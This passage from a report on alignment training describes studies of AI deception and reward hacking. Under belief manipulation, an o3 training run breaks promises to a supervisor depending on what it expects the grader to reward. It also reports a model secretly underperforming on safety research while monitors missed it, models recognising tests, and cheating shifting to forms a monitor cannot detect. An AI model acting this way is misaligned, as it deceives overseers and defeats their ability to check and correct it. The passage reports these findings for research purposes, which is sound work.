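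OpenAI's work on false claims in GPT-5 shows a similar pattern, in a situation much like the kettle case. The company gave the reasoning version of the model tasks it could not complete, some with tools that returned errors, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. From the earlier o3 to GPT-5, the share of deceptive answers fell from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken and from 87% to 9% when a question referred to a missing image. Both tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside set of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%. The tests use different measures and the two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a rough indication that the benefit shrinks as tasks become less like those used in training.

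The best evidence for a broad improvement comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The OpenAI team trained two models with the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on only the standard training data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by synthetic conversations. These conversations called for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. The team rewarded replies that met a rubric written for each conversation.

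The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and safety, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model trained on these still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code, and direct overlap between training and test subjects can't explain those improvements.

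In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with open models and their own data. They got similar results with GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker ones with two other models. They suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

OpenAI's researchers wrote the conversations to be difficult and varied instead of collecting them from an agent's failures. The experiment shows that rubric-scored training can improve alignment broadly, but a loop that trains on near-identical refund errors might not do so. Variety seems to help, since Chen and colleagues also found that training on several benchmarks generalised where training on one did not. The health-only result suggests that the range of judgements a model must make may matter more than the range of subjects, but this rests on a single comparison.

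An operator can't assume that an agent that does well on one alignment evaluation will do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment evaluations and found an average rank correlation between evaluations of only 0.107. This is more than chance would produce, and they take it as a sign of shared underlying traits. But the correlation is far too weak for an operator to conclude that an agent that makes fewer false promises has also become more careful with private data.

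### Why other behaviour changes at all

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model of when training in some situations changes behaviour in others. In the model, an agent starts with a bias, and a trainer prescribes its actions in certain situations. The agent adjusts its bias to fit those actions without moving too far from its original bias, then acts on the new bias in all other situations.

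Because the bias moves only part of the way, the trainer does best by over-correcting, demanding more than the ideal behaviour in the trained cases. But if the agent's bias can differ freely from one situation to the next, the agent can satisfy the training without changing anywhere else, and the wider benefit disappears. The shop's agent might learn to check the payment record before promising a refund but still guess about parcels. CARE's minimal repairs protect good behaviour in the trained case but, by this reasoning, do less to improve behaviour elsewhere. It is an open question whether language models adjust as the theory assumes.

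Behaviour that nobody scored can also change because it happens to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. For a simple reweighting of the model's possible replies to one request, it reduces to:

change in the trait's share = covariance of w and z

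Here z is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is the factor by which one training update multiplies the reply's probability. The covariance is positive if replies with the trait have a higher w, on average, than replies without it.

Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 attempts at a refund task. The judge passes half of them, and flattery appears in 30 of the passing attempts and 20 of the failing ones. An update multiplies the probability of each passing attempt by 1.2 and each failing one by 0.8. The share of attempts with flattery rises from 50% to 52% (30 × 1.2 + 20 × 0.8), although the rubric does not mention flattery. If later updates keep favouring passing attempts by the same ratio, the share approaches 60%, which is the proportion of passing attempts that contain flattery.

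Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also suppress a useful trait, such as asking a clarifying question, if that trait is more common in failed attempts. An operator can check for this before training by measuring a few unscored traits in both passing and failing attempts.

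### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also come to behave well because it expects a grader to reward it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from reward hacking. A model that considers faking a test result, reasons that the grader would probably notice, and then solves the task properly is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. It does what the developer wanted, but it might not if it thought nobody would check.

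Ordinary tests can't reveal this motive as long as the grader and the developer want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about their grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
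2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. For a neutral coding habit, such as using double quotes instead of single ones, the measure is:

gap = log-odds of the habit when the grader prefers it − log-odds when the other party prefers it

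The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew from the early to the late stages whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less certain on some others.

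They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. When told that the grader rewards finishing, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, but being told that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. Its good behaviour in the honesty condition seems to have depended largely on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

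Learning the exploits covered in the previous section may also strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. For one coding habit, beliefs about the grader shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

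The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They do not describe the released o3, which had further training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reward-seeking may depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning. The documents may also not have changed Olmo's beliefs strongly enough, which Højmark and colleagues say can produce a false negative.

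A theoretical argument suggests that more varied training increases the risk of reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, training can reinforce a task-specific trick in at most 10 updates, but it can reinforce reasoning about the grader in all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, develops this idea in a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

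Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents van der Weij and colleagues' more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. This is awkward for an operator, because variety also seems to help good behaviour generalise. Better alignment could explain the broad improvements that Jagadeesh and colleagues found, but a model that had become better at recognising what alignment graders reward might also score higher on many evaluations. Repeating the experiment with changed beliefs on their model would help to separate the two explanations.

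Some loops are more exposed to this problem than others. Cursor trains its agent directly on a reward, as in the o3 experiment. CARE's self-distillation is less likely to teach the model to predict a score, although nobody has tested CARE-31B for reward-seeking. Loops that edit only prompts don't change the model's weights, but the model may already have learned reward-seeking from its developer's training.

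### What live conversations can and can't correct

Scoring real conversations has a clear advantage over scoring artificial ones, because models often suspect that they are being tested and ordinary customer conversations contain fewer clues that suggest a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between a grader and users as a test and submitted the code users would prefer. A developer who assumed that the model would do the same outside a test would overestimate its loyalty to users.

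Real traffic also contains failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the promises of background work that Sheahan found. It can also show where a known failure is concentrated. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two topics it described as exceptions. OpenAI's overall reductions for GPT-5 could hide similar differences between topics.

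But a failure in the data leads to a correction only if the evaluator detects it. In OpenAI's April 2025 A/B test, users were already talking to the sycophantic model, but the company's metrics counted their approval as a good sign. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly missed GPT-6 Astra doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising a model in training for the cheating a monitor detects can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

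*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is sabotaging the work. These errors could leave developers confident in a model that is not aligned.

Live traffic may also become less informative once a loop has trained on it. If the evaluator can score any customer's conversation, a reward-seeking agent has a reason to behave well in all of them. The operator would then measure how the agent behaves when it expects to be scored, which may differ from how it behaves on a task it thinks no one will check. This is an inference from the o3 experiments, and no published study of a deployed loop has tested it.

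An operator can reduce these risks by keeping some measures out of the loop. The shop might train on refund conversations but have people regularly check a random sample of delivery and privacy conversations, without training on what they find. If false promises became rarer only in the refund conversations, the improvement would be narrow. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly found kind of failure into a realistic test that the model can't easily recognise as one. The shop would need to keep some of those test cases out of training too, or it couldn't tell whether the next correction had carried over to cases outside the training data.
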